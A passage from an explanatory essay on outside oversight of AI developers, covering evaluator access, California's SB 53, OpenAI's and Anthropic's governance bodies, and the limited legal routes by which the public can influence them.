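Some evidence suggests that outsiders can do useful work on these terms. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report on it. But OpenAI's employees, who had an employee's access all along, saw the message board in May and did not recognise the danger. Besides access, evaluators would need enough time to follow up what they notice, the right to publish it, and somebody with a duty to act on it.

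So far the promise of access is mostly voluntary. A 2025 California law, SB 53, penalises large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outsiders, but the framework it wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from them.

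### What an outsider can find out or change

Anyone can read the companies' safety frameworks and the reports they publish with new models. OpenAI must also publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year, with the first due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain called for this report to cover when the committee had used its powers and what resources it had. The agreement doesn't specifically require either.

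Much of the most useful information came out because a court or a securities law required it. Kolter testified about the OpenAI committee's two delays, and Anthropic disclosed the founders' control because it was selling shares. Outsiders still cannot read the contract behind the OpenAI committee's right of approval, so they cannot tell whether "safety and security" covers a decision to keep training a model or only a decision to release it.

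The public has much less influence over these boards and committees than information about them. Nobody outside the companies votes for OpenAI's directors or Anthropic's trustees, and buying Anthropic shares gives the buyer almost no say. Under Delaware law, stockholders who together own at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's shares can sue its directors for failing to balance interests as the law requires. People the company harms cannot bring that kind of suit if they own no shares.

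The closest thing to a public vote is the election of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce their agreement with OpenAI. About one in eight Americans lives in those two states. No elected official has negotiated a similar agreement with Anthropic.
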